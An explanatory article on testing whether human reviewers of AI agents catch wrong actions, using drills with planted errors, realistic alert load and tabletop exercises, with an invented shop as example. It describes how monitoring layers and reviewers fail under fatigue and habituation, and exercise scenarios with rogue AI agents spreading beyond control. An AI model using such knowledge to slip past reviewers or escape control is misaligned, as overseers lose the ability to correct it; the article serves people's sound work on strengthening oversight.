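# Testing Human Oversight of AI with Drills under Realistic Alert Load

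## What an oversight drill tests

An oversight drill tests whether the people who supervise an organisation's AI systems can notice a wrong action and stop it in time. Companies and public bodies now let AI systems pay out money, sort job applications and change customers' records, and they often defend the practice by pointing to a person who approves each action, or who watches and can step in. Some drills are tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a scenario under a leader and nobody operates the real system. Others are live drills, in which staff must respond at their real or simulated screens.

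An oversight drill tests the reviewer, who either approves an AI system's actions or watches them and can stop them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from an interdisciplinary seminar, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns one or more people to monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this framework, oversight must make harm less likely or less severe, so having a person at a screen is not enough. The framework also covers slower work, such as developers watching for a model's decline over many weeks, but drills mostly test real-time oversight, where a person deals with single actions as they come.

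### Two desks at an invented company

A reviewer can oversee an AI system in two ways. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it, so work stops when the reviewer is away. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so it keeps running unsupervised if the reviewer leaves.

Larkfield, an invented online shop with one desk of each kind, will serve as the example from here on. At its approval desk, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) reads customers' complaints and proposes refunds. No refund is paid until a reviewer approves it. Each reviewer decides 200 proposals a day, so an eight-hour shift without breaks would allow two minutes and 24 seconds for each.

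At the monitoring desk, one person watches the agents that reissue lost orders and correct delivery addresses without asking anyone. The person gets 10 alerts an hour, and each takes five minutes on average. That leaves ten minutes an hour to notice anything that raised no alert. If four alerts arrive together, the last waits 15 minutes before anyone opens it, and the agent behind it may keep acting in the meantime.

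An "alert" here is any item a reviewer is asked to decide on, including both the refund proposals at the first desk and the warnings at the second. Alert load covers the number of alerts, how they bunch in time, and how much other work competes with them. A test at a comfortable pace may be weak evidence of how a reviewer performs when the usual pace is punishing.

Prevalence, the share of alerts that call for intervention, matters just as much. Suppose one refund proposal in a hundred is wrong. A reviewer at Larkfield who handles 200 proposals a day then sees two bad ones, and could approve all 200 unread and still be right 99 per cent of the time. Nobody could tell from the daily figures that the proposals had gone unread. Drill organisers therefore use planted errors, which are faults they deliberately add to the reviewer's stream, such as a refund for boots that Larkfield already refunded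 last week. They know how many errors they planted, so they can count how many the reviewer sent back.

Long runs of good proposals also make reviewers less critical, through habituation and automation bias. Habituation is the decline of scrutiny as a reviewer approves the same kind of request again and again, and it would happen even if a human colleague proposed the refunds. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a suggestion because a machine made it. It typically leads to errors of omission at the monitoring desk, when the reviewer does nothing because the system raised no warning, and errors of commission at the approval desk, when the reviewer follows a wrong suggestion.

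*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical work, cites a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey that found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training alone does not prevent it. It also cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Even if Larkfield trained its reviewers and showed them the agent's reasons for every refund, it would still not know whether they catch bad refunds.

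*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of how far penalties can enforce human oversight, cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure is a share of errors, not a rate per scan, and the clinicians were making diagnoses with help rather than clearing a queue of an agent's proposals. The study is therefore good evidence that the bias can cause a large share of errors, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many bad refunds would get past Larkfield's approval desk.

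### What a drill measures that an approval log cannot

Drills produce three main measurements. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers detect and reject. Drills also need to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that reviewers wrongly reject, because a reviewer who rejected every item would have a perfect catch rate. Intervention latency is the time from the start of a fault until the intervention takes effect. Override compliance is whether reviewers override the system when the rules require it, and whether the system and other staff then follow the override.

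Most organisations already have a log of reviewers' decisions, but it can't replace a drill. Larkfield's log records the reviewer's name, the time and the word "approved" for each refund, so a careful reviewer leaves the same 200 lines as one who clicks without reading. The log can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because it doesn't mark which refunds were wrong, or latency, because it records when the reviewer decided but not when the fault began. A log full of approvals also can't show whether an override would have worked, because nobody tried one.

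The review times in the log give some evidence of how carefully a reviewer works. A reviewer who clears refunds in two seconds each is clearly not reading them. But a slow reviewer is not necessarily careful, since a phone call could also explain the delay.

Others have reached the same view of records. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* holds that a person's recorded acceptance of an item does not establish that the item is correct. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer formally exists but lacks the time, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. They want organisations to test explicitly whether reviewers can do so, rather than just claim that a human is in the loop. Their suggested indicators include average review time, the rates of override and escalation, and the detection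 rate of seeded errors (the catch rate). Their perspective article does not estimate how common fictional oversight is.

A missed planted error still needs explaining, and here the framework from Gaube and colleagues is useful, because it splits successful oversight into five preconditions. Take the boots that Larkfield refunded last week:

- The reviewer's screen has to show last week's refund (information availability).
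- The reviewer has to notice it (information detection).
- The reviewer has to understand that it makes today's proposal a duplicate (information interpretation).
- The reviewer needs the authority, the skill and the willingness to reject the proposal (oversight capability).
- The rejection has to be available and has to work, which at Larkfield means that it lands before the money leaves (intervention feasibility).

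Oversight can fail to catch the boots case at any of these points, and the score is the same each time. If the screen never showed the earlier refund, retraining the reviewer would waste money and be unfair. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can turn reviewers into scapegoats for failures that began with designers or managers.

The same framework describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective, which help decide what a desk's drill should look for. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, so the delay matters most. Error detection means spotting bad behaviour and deciding whether to override it, which is the approval desk's daily work. Synergy, the most demanding, means the person steps in on bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that person and machine together do better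 than either would separately. An approval desk with a high catch rate and a high false-alarm rate has achieved error detection but not synergy.

### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that turns human oversight into a legal duty, and it applies that duty to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 deals with how providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, design and supply them. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

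- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

The article sets a stricter rule for identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border work. The second person may still sign off without checking the match. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that it would become unclear which of the two was responsible.

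The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, though these logs alone show little about the reviewers.

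None of this binds anyone yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* and *Article 26* both give 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk systems under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which concerns AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the Act, postponed the start to these dates. Shop refunds appear in neither annex, so Larkfield would probably fall outside both articles and would run its drills for its own reasons.

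Neither article requires anyone to test the reviewers themselves. Article 14 is about what the system's design makes possible, and a provider could supply a working stop button that no one presses in time. Article 26 comes closer by mentioning "competence", which a drill would be a sensible way to demonstrate, but it names no test. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes Article 14 as a capability standard that requires a human to be able to override the system, an ability that a regulator can verify no better than a client can.

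Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of ways to check human oversight. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. At the other end is essentially a live drill, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while testers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. The drill costs far more and needs people who know how to run studies on human subjects, and its results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also not clear how often to repeat it, for example after a system update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with empirical tests where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also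 point out that if the way to test compliance is left unsettled, almost any arrangement could pass.

European standards bodies have since produced a draft standard. DIN, the German standards institute, published its version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and it was open for public comment until 7 October. Its table of contents lists clauses on "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias". The last heading is the nearest thing to a reviewer test in the Act and its official supporting documents, but it doesn't specify who must test whom. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft, the document is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A supplier can test an interface on sample users, but it can't find out how a customer's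 own staff perform late on a Friday with a growing queue.

The clearest official call for drills is in the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for those institutions. It has no legal force, and the EDPS says it is not a formal compliance test. EDPS (2025) had already called many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions overly optimistic. The checklist includes regularly inserting anomalies into operators' work and recording accuracy and speed for each exercise, provided that the test neither harms the operators' performance nor affects members of the public. Other items serve the same purpose: a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work,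 rotation to prevent habituation, and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

Private companies have even less to go on. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, contracts will have to settle the question "is the human fallback real?" until late 2027, if anything does. A business customer that wants an answer before then must write the drill into its contract.

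## How alert load wears down review, and how to reproduce it

A reviewer who catches nine out of ten planted errors on a quiet morning may catch far fewer at the end of a busy week. Most research on this decline comes from airport security and breast-cancer screening, where people also look through long runs of harmless items for a few bad ones. Direct evidence about people who review AI agents is newer and mostly concerns software code. Larkfield's refund proposals are text and figures rather than X-ray images, so the screening findings should be a better guide to the direction of the effect there than to its size.

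### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that experimenters have raised the share of missed targets from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent, and sometimes higher, by making targets rarer and changing nothing else.

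Training doesn't remove the effect. In a 2013 study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked newly trained airport screeners to search X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Banned objects were scarce in the first three sets and plentiful in the fourth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth, where the objects were scarce again. If a drill organiser packs an hour with bad refunds, reviewers are tested under conditions like those of the fourth set, although their ordinary work is more like the first three.

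The effect also appears when people watch for events, as the reviewer at Larkfield's monitoring desk does. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes experiments simulating surveillance through several cameras. Participants missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25 per cent when threats were more frequent.

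When problems are rare, people's readiness to object seems to change more than their ability to see a problem. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets and one where about half the items contained a target. When targets were rare, people were much readier to answer "nothing there", with an average shift of 1.80 on a standardised scale where 0.8 usually counts as large. Their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. Few of the experiments tested a prevalence below 1 per cent.

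A quiz in which half the refunds are wrong is therefore a poor test of Larkfield's reviewers. They might score very well because they know what a duplicate refund looks like, yet still let duplicates through at the desk because they have come to expect good proposals. In the pooled experiments, the shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because they were told nearly every time that there had been nothing to find. So a drill should give reviewers feedback only as often as they get it in their real work.

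Planted errors can distort the result by making errors less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls. One in ten ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers then mixed 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones, which raised overall prevalence from 10 to 25 per cent, and gave feedback on the extra ones. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Later experiments suggested that they improved because Ts seemed more common, not because of the feedback, and that the benefit was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. If Larkfield planted dozens of duplicate refunds, its reviewers would probably become unusually good at spotting duplicates, and the drill would overstate their normal performance.

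Prevalence also differs between kinds of error. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, drew on millions of searches and found that people are especially likely to miss exceedingly rare items. They note that about 0.5 per cent of mammograms show cancer, but one sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05 per cent. Suppose that most of Larkfield's bad proposals are duplicates, and only one proposal in 5,000 would send money to a stranger's account. A reviewer who handles 200 a day would meet that fault about once every 25 working days, and a good catch rate for duplicates would be little evidence that the reviewer would catch it.

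### Attention over a shift

Under EU rules, airport screeners who have inspected X-ray images for 20 minutes must take a ten-minute break or move to another task. The doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) says this limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic vigilance experiments, in which Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after 30 minutes.

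Evidence from working airports shows a smaller effect. Airports project images of fictional threats onto between 1 and 4 per cent of the X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener spots them, so they have in effect run live drills with planted errors for years. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed these records for sessions of up to 30 minutes. Buser reports that the catch rate fell by two percentage points with time on task, and only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. The researchers couldn't measure false alarms, so they couldn't tell whether tired screeners had become worse at seeing threats or less willing to flag them.

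In a laboratory, Buser had 71 professional screeners each search images for an hour on two occasions, once with threats in one in eight images and once with threats in half of them. Their ability to detect threats did not decline over the hour, whether or not they took breaks, although those without breaks reported more distress. Buser had told them how common threats would be, but they adjusted only after about 20 minutes of searching. In the session with fewer threats, they then became readier to pass a bag. A ten-minute drill could therefore end before reviewers settle into their usual way of working.

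Buser then ran a four-month trial at an airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to an hour and stop when they felt tired. They stopped after 35 minutes on average. The catch rate fell with time on task only when the pace was high. Differences between individual screeners accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in catches, while time, pace and the other measured conditions together accounted for less than 2 per cent. Larkfield shouldn't assume one reviewer's result holds for the whole desk.

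The strongest evidence against an inevitable decline comes from medicine. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. Screening found cancer in about 0.8 per cent of the women, close to the 1 per cent of bad refunds at Larkfield. The experts' detection of cancer did not fall over as many as 200 cases without a substantial break. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7 per cent to 3.2. In one arm of the trial, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so easier cases late in the session are unlikely to explain the result. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite a Norwegian study that found a small drop in detected cancers as sessions went on.

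Control over the pace may explain much of the difference. The mammogram readers could decide when to move on and when to rest, but the air force observers could not. Larkfield's approval desk resembles mammography as long as its reviewers can choose their own pace, but less so once a daily quota of 200 puts them under pressure. At the monitoring desk, alerts arrive whether or not the reviewer is ready. This evidence does not support applying a 20-minute limit to every kind of review, but it gives organisers a good reason to run drills at the real pace and for a realistic length of time.

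### Approval as a habit

Habituation can build up over months, so a drill that lasts an afternoon can't show it developing. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it in public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AI agents propose code changes there, and human reviewers approve them, ask for revisions or leave comments. The researchers studied 11,429 reviews written over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten proposals from agents.

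The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. The rise between the earlier and later halves was smaller, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths, from 1.01 to 0.79 a review, and the people whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Overall, 52 per cent of people became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

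In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January 2025 to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The agents' proposals had not become noticeably shorter either.

But the agents' code may have improved. Their developers updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. They treat the drop in comments as a sign of habituation, arguing that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, however, which weakens this argument. Approval seemed to follow a reviewer's own experience more than the date, which is a more useful clue. In separate models for 343 reviewers, approval rose with experience for 65 per cent of them, and with the date for only 46 per cent. Experience and time are still hard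 to separate, because everyone gains experience as the months pass.

Planted errors could help Larkfield tell whether its reviewers have become less careful. If it planted equally difficult errors in March and September, and the same reviewers caught fewer in September, their scrutiny would have weakened whether or not the agent had improved. An improving agent could cause the drop, because reviewers who see fewer errors may check less carefully.

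Reviewers also develop shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This can be sensible when time is short, but it fails when the tests don't cover the fault. The interviews show that experienced people work this way, but not how many errors they miss as a result.

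### Why more review can catch less

In Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a simple formula represents a reviewer who tires as the items mount up:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, and ℓ is the number of items the reviewer has handled so far. C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of items they can handle before fatigue sets in. Until then, reliability is 1. After that, each item lowers reliability by the slope, which Turan sets at 0.02, until it reaches a floor, r_min, of 0.2.

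Suppose a Larkfield reviewer has a capacity of 50. On the 60th proposal, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 10, or 0.8. On the 75th it is 0.5, and from the 90th onwards it stays at 0.2. On a day with 200 proposals, the reviewer would handle more than half of them at 0.2. Average reliability over the day would be 0.478, so if bad refunds were spread evenly, the reviewer would stop about 48 of every 100.

Now suppose that Larkfield adds an automatic filter, which sends the 100 riskiest proposals to the reviewer and pays the other 100 without review. The reviewer's average reliability rises to 0.756, but some bad refunds never reach the desk. Whether the change helps depends on the filter:

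| Proposals sent to the reviewer each day | Bad refunds that reach the reviewer, per 100 | Average reliability | Bad refunds stopped, per 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 200 | 100 | 0.478 | 48 |
| The riskiest 100, with a good filter | 80 | 0.756 | 60 |
| 100 chosen at random | 50 | 0.756 | 38 |

With these numbers, the filter has to put about 64 of every 100 bad refunds in the riskier half before sending only that half becomes safer than sending everything. In this model, each harmless proposal uses up some of the reviewer's capacity and leaves less for a bad refund that arrives later.

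Turan ran the same kind of calculation on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. A language model scored the risk of the less obvious ones. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72 per cent of the actions to the reviewer and let 22 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39 per cent when the reviewer saw everything. For a reviewer with a capacity of 10, the best policy sent 64 per cent of the actions and let 56 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 69 per cent when the reviewer saw everything.

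These results come from a simulation, not from observing people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real reviewers, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from this assumption. The formula leaves out recovery during breaks and assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect. About two thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, so the best shares of 64 and 72 per cent don't apply to a desk where one proposal in a hundred is wrong. In the English mammography data, detection had not fallen by the 200th case, which is evidence against the assumed curve, at least for experts who set their own pace.

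Larkfield could test the formula by planting comparable errors early, midway and late in the shift. Over enough shifts, this could show whether its reviewers' catch rate falls and roughly when the decline begins.

### Benchmarks for alert volume

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way multi-agent systems can fail. The best-known numerical limits on alert volume come from refineries, chemical plants and similar sites, where control-room operators respond to alarms while running the plant.

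Under ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing industrial alarms, an average of about six alarms an hour for each operator is very likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most an operator can manage. Under the same standard, fewer than 1 per cent of ten-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms. The figures in EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, are similar. An average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable.

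Larkfield's monitoring desk gets 10 alerts an hour, which is between the two ISA benchmarks. Each alert takes five minutes, so 12 would fill the hour. The approval desk gets 25 proposals an hour, but the benchmarks fit it badly because its reviewers have no plant to run and deciding on proposals is their main job. The benchmarks also describe how many alarms an operator can handle, not how many faults the operator will catch. Organisers can use them to recognise an overloaded desk, but if the real desk gets 40 alerts an hour, the drill needs 40 as well, even though that exceeds the benchmarks.

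AI developers have published few comparable figures. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that checked the sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. In five months it produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from tens of millions of sessions, and none of the highest severity. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. That is roughly seven alerts a day, or at most one for every 10,000 sessions. This would be a light load even for one person if each case were quick to resolve, but the total doesn't show how long investigations took or how many bad sessions raised no alert.

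OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement, with four automated layers before any human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. Layers like these can change the number of alerts that reach people and the share that are real. A drill for the people at the end should therefore use the alerts that come out of the last layer, not raw agent traffic. Organisers need a separate test, with faults introduced before the first layer, to find out what the automated layers miss.

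### Building a realistic load

The most direct way to build a realistic load is to record the desk's traffic and replay it. Larkfield could save several weeks of refund proposals and warnings, with their arrival times and everything the reviewer could see at the time. The replay needs the original screens because current customer records would show what happened to each refund afterwards and give away the answer. Larkfield should replace customers' names and bank details with invented ones that stay consistent across screens, or reviewers will see mismatches that weren't in the original data. The recording should include an ordinary day and one of the worst, such as the first Monday after Christmas.

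Replay works well for the approval desk, where each proposal waits for a decision. It is less suitable for the monitoring desk, because a recorded agent keeps reissuing orders after the reviewer presses stop. That desk needs a simulation in which the agent responds to the reviewer, with the recording supplying the timing and background alerts.

Organisers should keep the original gaps between alerts. If they spread the monitoring desk's 10 alerts an hour evenly, one would arrive every six minutes, and a reviewer who needed five minutes for each would never have a queue. On the real desk, four may arrive together and then nothing for 20 minutes. The average is the same, but only the uneven load would show whether the reviewer rushes when alerts pile up.

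Prevalence is harder to reproduce, because the log doesn't show which approved refunds were wrong. Larkfield would have to check a random sample more carefully than the desk normally has time for. If it found ten bad proposals in a sample of 1,000, its best estimate would be 1 per cent, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. It should also check the items it plans to replay. Otherwise, a reviewer who catches an error that the desk originally missed will appear to have rejected a correct proposal.

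Planted errors should then replace some of the recorded errors where possible, so that the total stays close to normal. A reviewer who usually sees two bad proposals in 200 could get one real error and one planted one. If the organisers added ten planted errors to the usual two, 12 items in 210 would be wrong, and prevalence would be nearly six times its usual level. At low prevalence, each shift produces very little data, so the drill has to run over many shifts or include many reviewers. Airports accept the same trade-off when they spread a small number of fictional threats over months of work. At the monitoring desk, the organisers also need to leave in the false alarms, because removing them would make every alert seem worth opening.

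The drill should also include the reviewers' other work. If Larkfield's reviewers answer phone calls and train new colleagues between refunds, they should do so during the test. The EDPS checklist advises against giving operators other tasks during oversight work, but a drill that removes those tasks temporarily won't measure how reviewers perform under their normal conditions. Reviewers should also keep their usual shortcuts. If they normally rely on a green tick from a fraud filter, the drill should show the tick, including on some planted errors that the filter would have passed.

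The session needs to last into the part of the shift that worries the organisers, and some planted errors should fall there. The participants should be the people who normally do the work, because they have spent months approving it, and newly hired testers won't have had time to form that habit. To follow habituation as it develops, Larkfield would have to plant occasional errors in ordinary work over several months.

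Even under a realistic alert load, reviewers may work differently if they know they are taking part in a study. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence from medical imaging that performance in experiments does not match that in clinical practice. Larkfield can check for this by comparing the drill with its normal log for the same reviewers and similar proposals. If a reviewer usually spends 40 seconds on a refund but spends 90 during the drill, the drill's catch rate is probably higher than the desk's usual rate.

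## Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise takes few resources and shows whether reviewers know what they are allowed to do and whom to call. Staff only talk through an incident that a facilitator describes, so Larkfield could rehearse its response to a runaway agent without sending any wrong parcels.

Tabletop exercises come from emergency planning and computer security. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), which the US standards agency NIST published as Special Publication 800-84, describes them in the most detail. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) sets out the broader American doctrine for every kind of emergency. It separates discussion-based exercises, such as tabletops, from operations-based ones, which would include a live drill at Larkfield's screens.

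### From objectives to report

Organisers begin by writing down a question that an afternoon's discussion can answer, such as whether the night reviewer may stop an agent without asking anyone. A goal like "test our AI oversight" is too vague to score. Grance and colleagues advise writing the evaluation criteria before the exercise, so that the note-taker knows what to look for.

They also suggest that senior and operational staff first hold separate exercises, because their responsibilities differ, and then a joint one. Larkfield has another reason to separate them at first, because a reviewer may not want to admit in front of a director that stopping an agent feels risky. Sessions last two to eight hours for operational staff and two to four hours for senior staff. Planning takes at least a month. Participants should be trained in their roles beforehand, or the session will turn into a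 lesson.

The scenario should be short. Grance and colleagues warn that people who receive a long, detailed story often spend the session finding fault with it. Organisers then introduce new information through injects, which are scripted messages with a set time, sender, recipient, means of delivery and exact wording. A master list pairs each event with the action that organisers expect. The NIST guide describes injects for functional exercises, in which staff carry out their duties in a simulated setting. For tabletops, it relies more on questions that the facilitator can raise when discussion stalls. Injects still suit an oversight tabletop, because the decision to stop an agent depends on what the reviewer knows at each moment.

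The facilitator leads the discussion and evaluators record it on a scoring sheet, which FEMA calls an exercise evaluation guide. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes ready-made exercise packages, and its *CTEP Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) tells evaluators to take detailed notes but not to prompt players or answer their questions. Telling players where to find the stop procedure, for example, would hide the fact that none of them knew.

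CISA's *Higher Education Active Threat CTEP Situation Manual* (2021), written for attacks on campuses, sets two ground rules that work equally well for AI oversight. The exercise is "no-fault", so people can admit what they don't know. Participants may use only existing plans and equipment, so they can't propose switching the AI off if Larkfield has no switch for it.

In a debrief immediately after the exercise, participants discuss what went well, where they need more training and which parts of the plan need changing. The written report draws on their comments and the evaluators' notes. The *What to Expect Guide* (2024) from Secure Community Network, a security organisation for Jewish communities in North America, adds participants' feedback forms to these sources.

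CISA's *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2021) calls for a meeting between the draft and final reports, where people can dispute a finding or accept a task. Each task then needs an owner and a deadline. For example, a task written as "Improve night cover" will probably still be on the list next year, so it is better to write "The operations manager will add a second night contact by 15 January", which a colleague can check.

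### Exercises about AI incidents

In 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. They worked through how they would share information and coordinate their response to a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system.

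The exercise fed into a playbook for handling such incidents jointly. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft of that playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. Larkfield could do the same, using one session to find gaps in its stop procedure and another to test the new draft. CISA's exercises are less useful as evidence about reviewers because they dealt with cooperation between organisations rather than one person's decision to stop an agent.

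An exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, came closer to that decision, although its players took the roles of senior government officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the same scenario, each with a different group. Each group advised the US president after a huge cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and water and power systems. In the second half, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading.

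All four groups wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They asked for ways to stop particular systems instead of everything at once, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They also worried about the wider economic and social effects of their emergency measures. The doubts began in the first half, before the players knew that rogue agents were responsible, so that extreme twist doesn't fully explain them. But because 33 of the 50 participants were analysts rather than current or former officials, and nobody could test a real shutdown mechanism, the exercises are better evidence about which questions people ask than about whether a shutdown would work.

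Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe later exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using a fictional, government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The groups had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. A company could easily have the same problems. At Larkfield, staff could argue over whether 20 duplicate parcels are a glitch or an emergency, while the only person able to explain the agent's behaviour works for the supplier.

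### A Friday night at the monitoring desk

Larkfield wants to know who may stop its reissue agent, whom the reviewer should call at night, and what evidence the reviewer needs. The scenario begins at 23:00 on a Friday, with one reviewer on duty. A courier's tracking feed has failed, and parcels that arrived days ago now appear as lost. The agent sends replacements at a rate of 30 an hour, and the van that collects them leaves at 01:00. Participants don't know about the tracking feed at the start. They receive these injects:

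| Scenario time | Inject | Wrong orders so far | What evaluators score |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 23:20 | A warning shows reissues at three times the usual rate. Three older alerts are waiting. | 10 | Whether the reviewer may stop the agent alone, and which written rule gives that authority |
| 23:30 | A customer writes that her parcel came on Tuesday and asks why another is on its way. | 15 | What evidence justifies a stop, and where the reviewer can find it |
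| 23:40 | The on-call manager's phone goes to voicemail. | 20 | Who comes next on the list, and whether the reviewer has to wait for an answer |
| 23:50 | The warehouse supervisor wants the agent left running, because replacements for parcels that really are lost will otherwise miss the van. | 25 | Who decides when staff disagree, and how much to stop |
| Ten minutes after the group stops the agent | Two more reissued orders appear in the packing queue. | Depends on the stop | Who checks that the stop worked, who holds back the parcels, and who may restart the agent |

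Evaluators could award two points when the group gives a workable answer and finds it in the written procedure. A workable answer that depends on someone's memory would get one point, because that person may be on holiday next time. Giving no answer or two conflicting answers would get zero points. The score for each answer matters more than the total, because a group could get eight points out of ten and still have nobody who is allowed to stop the agent at night.

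If the group stops the agent at 23:20, evaluators should record the decision, and the facilitator should move to the last inject. Afterwards the facilitator can return to the voicemail and the supervisor's objection, because Larkfield still needs to know whether its call list works.

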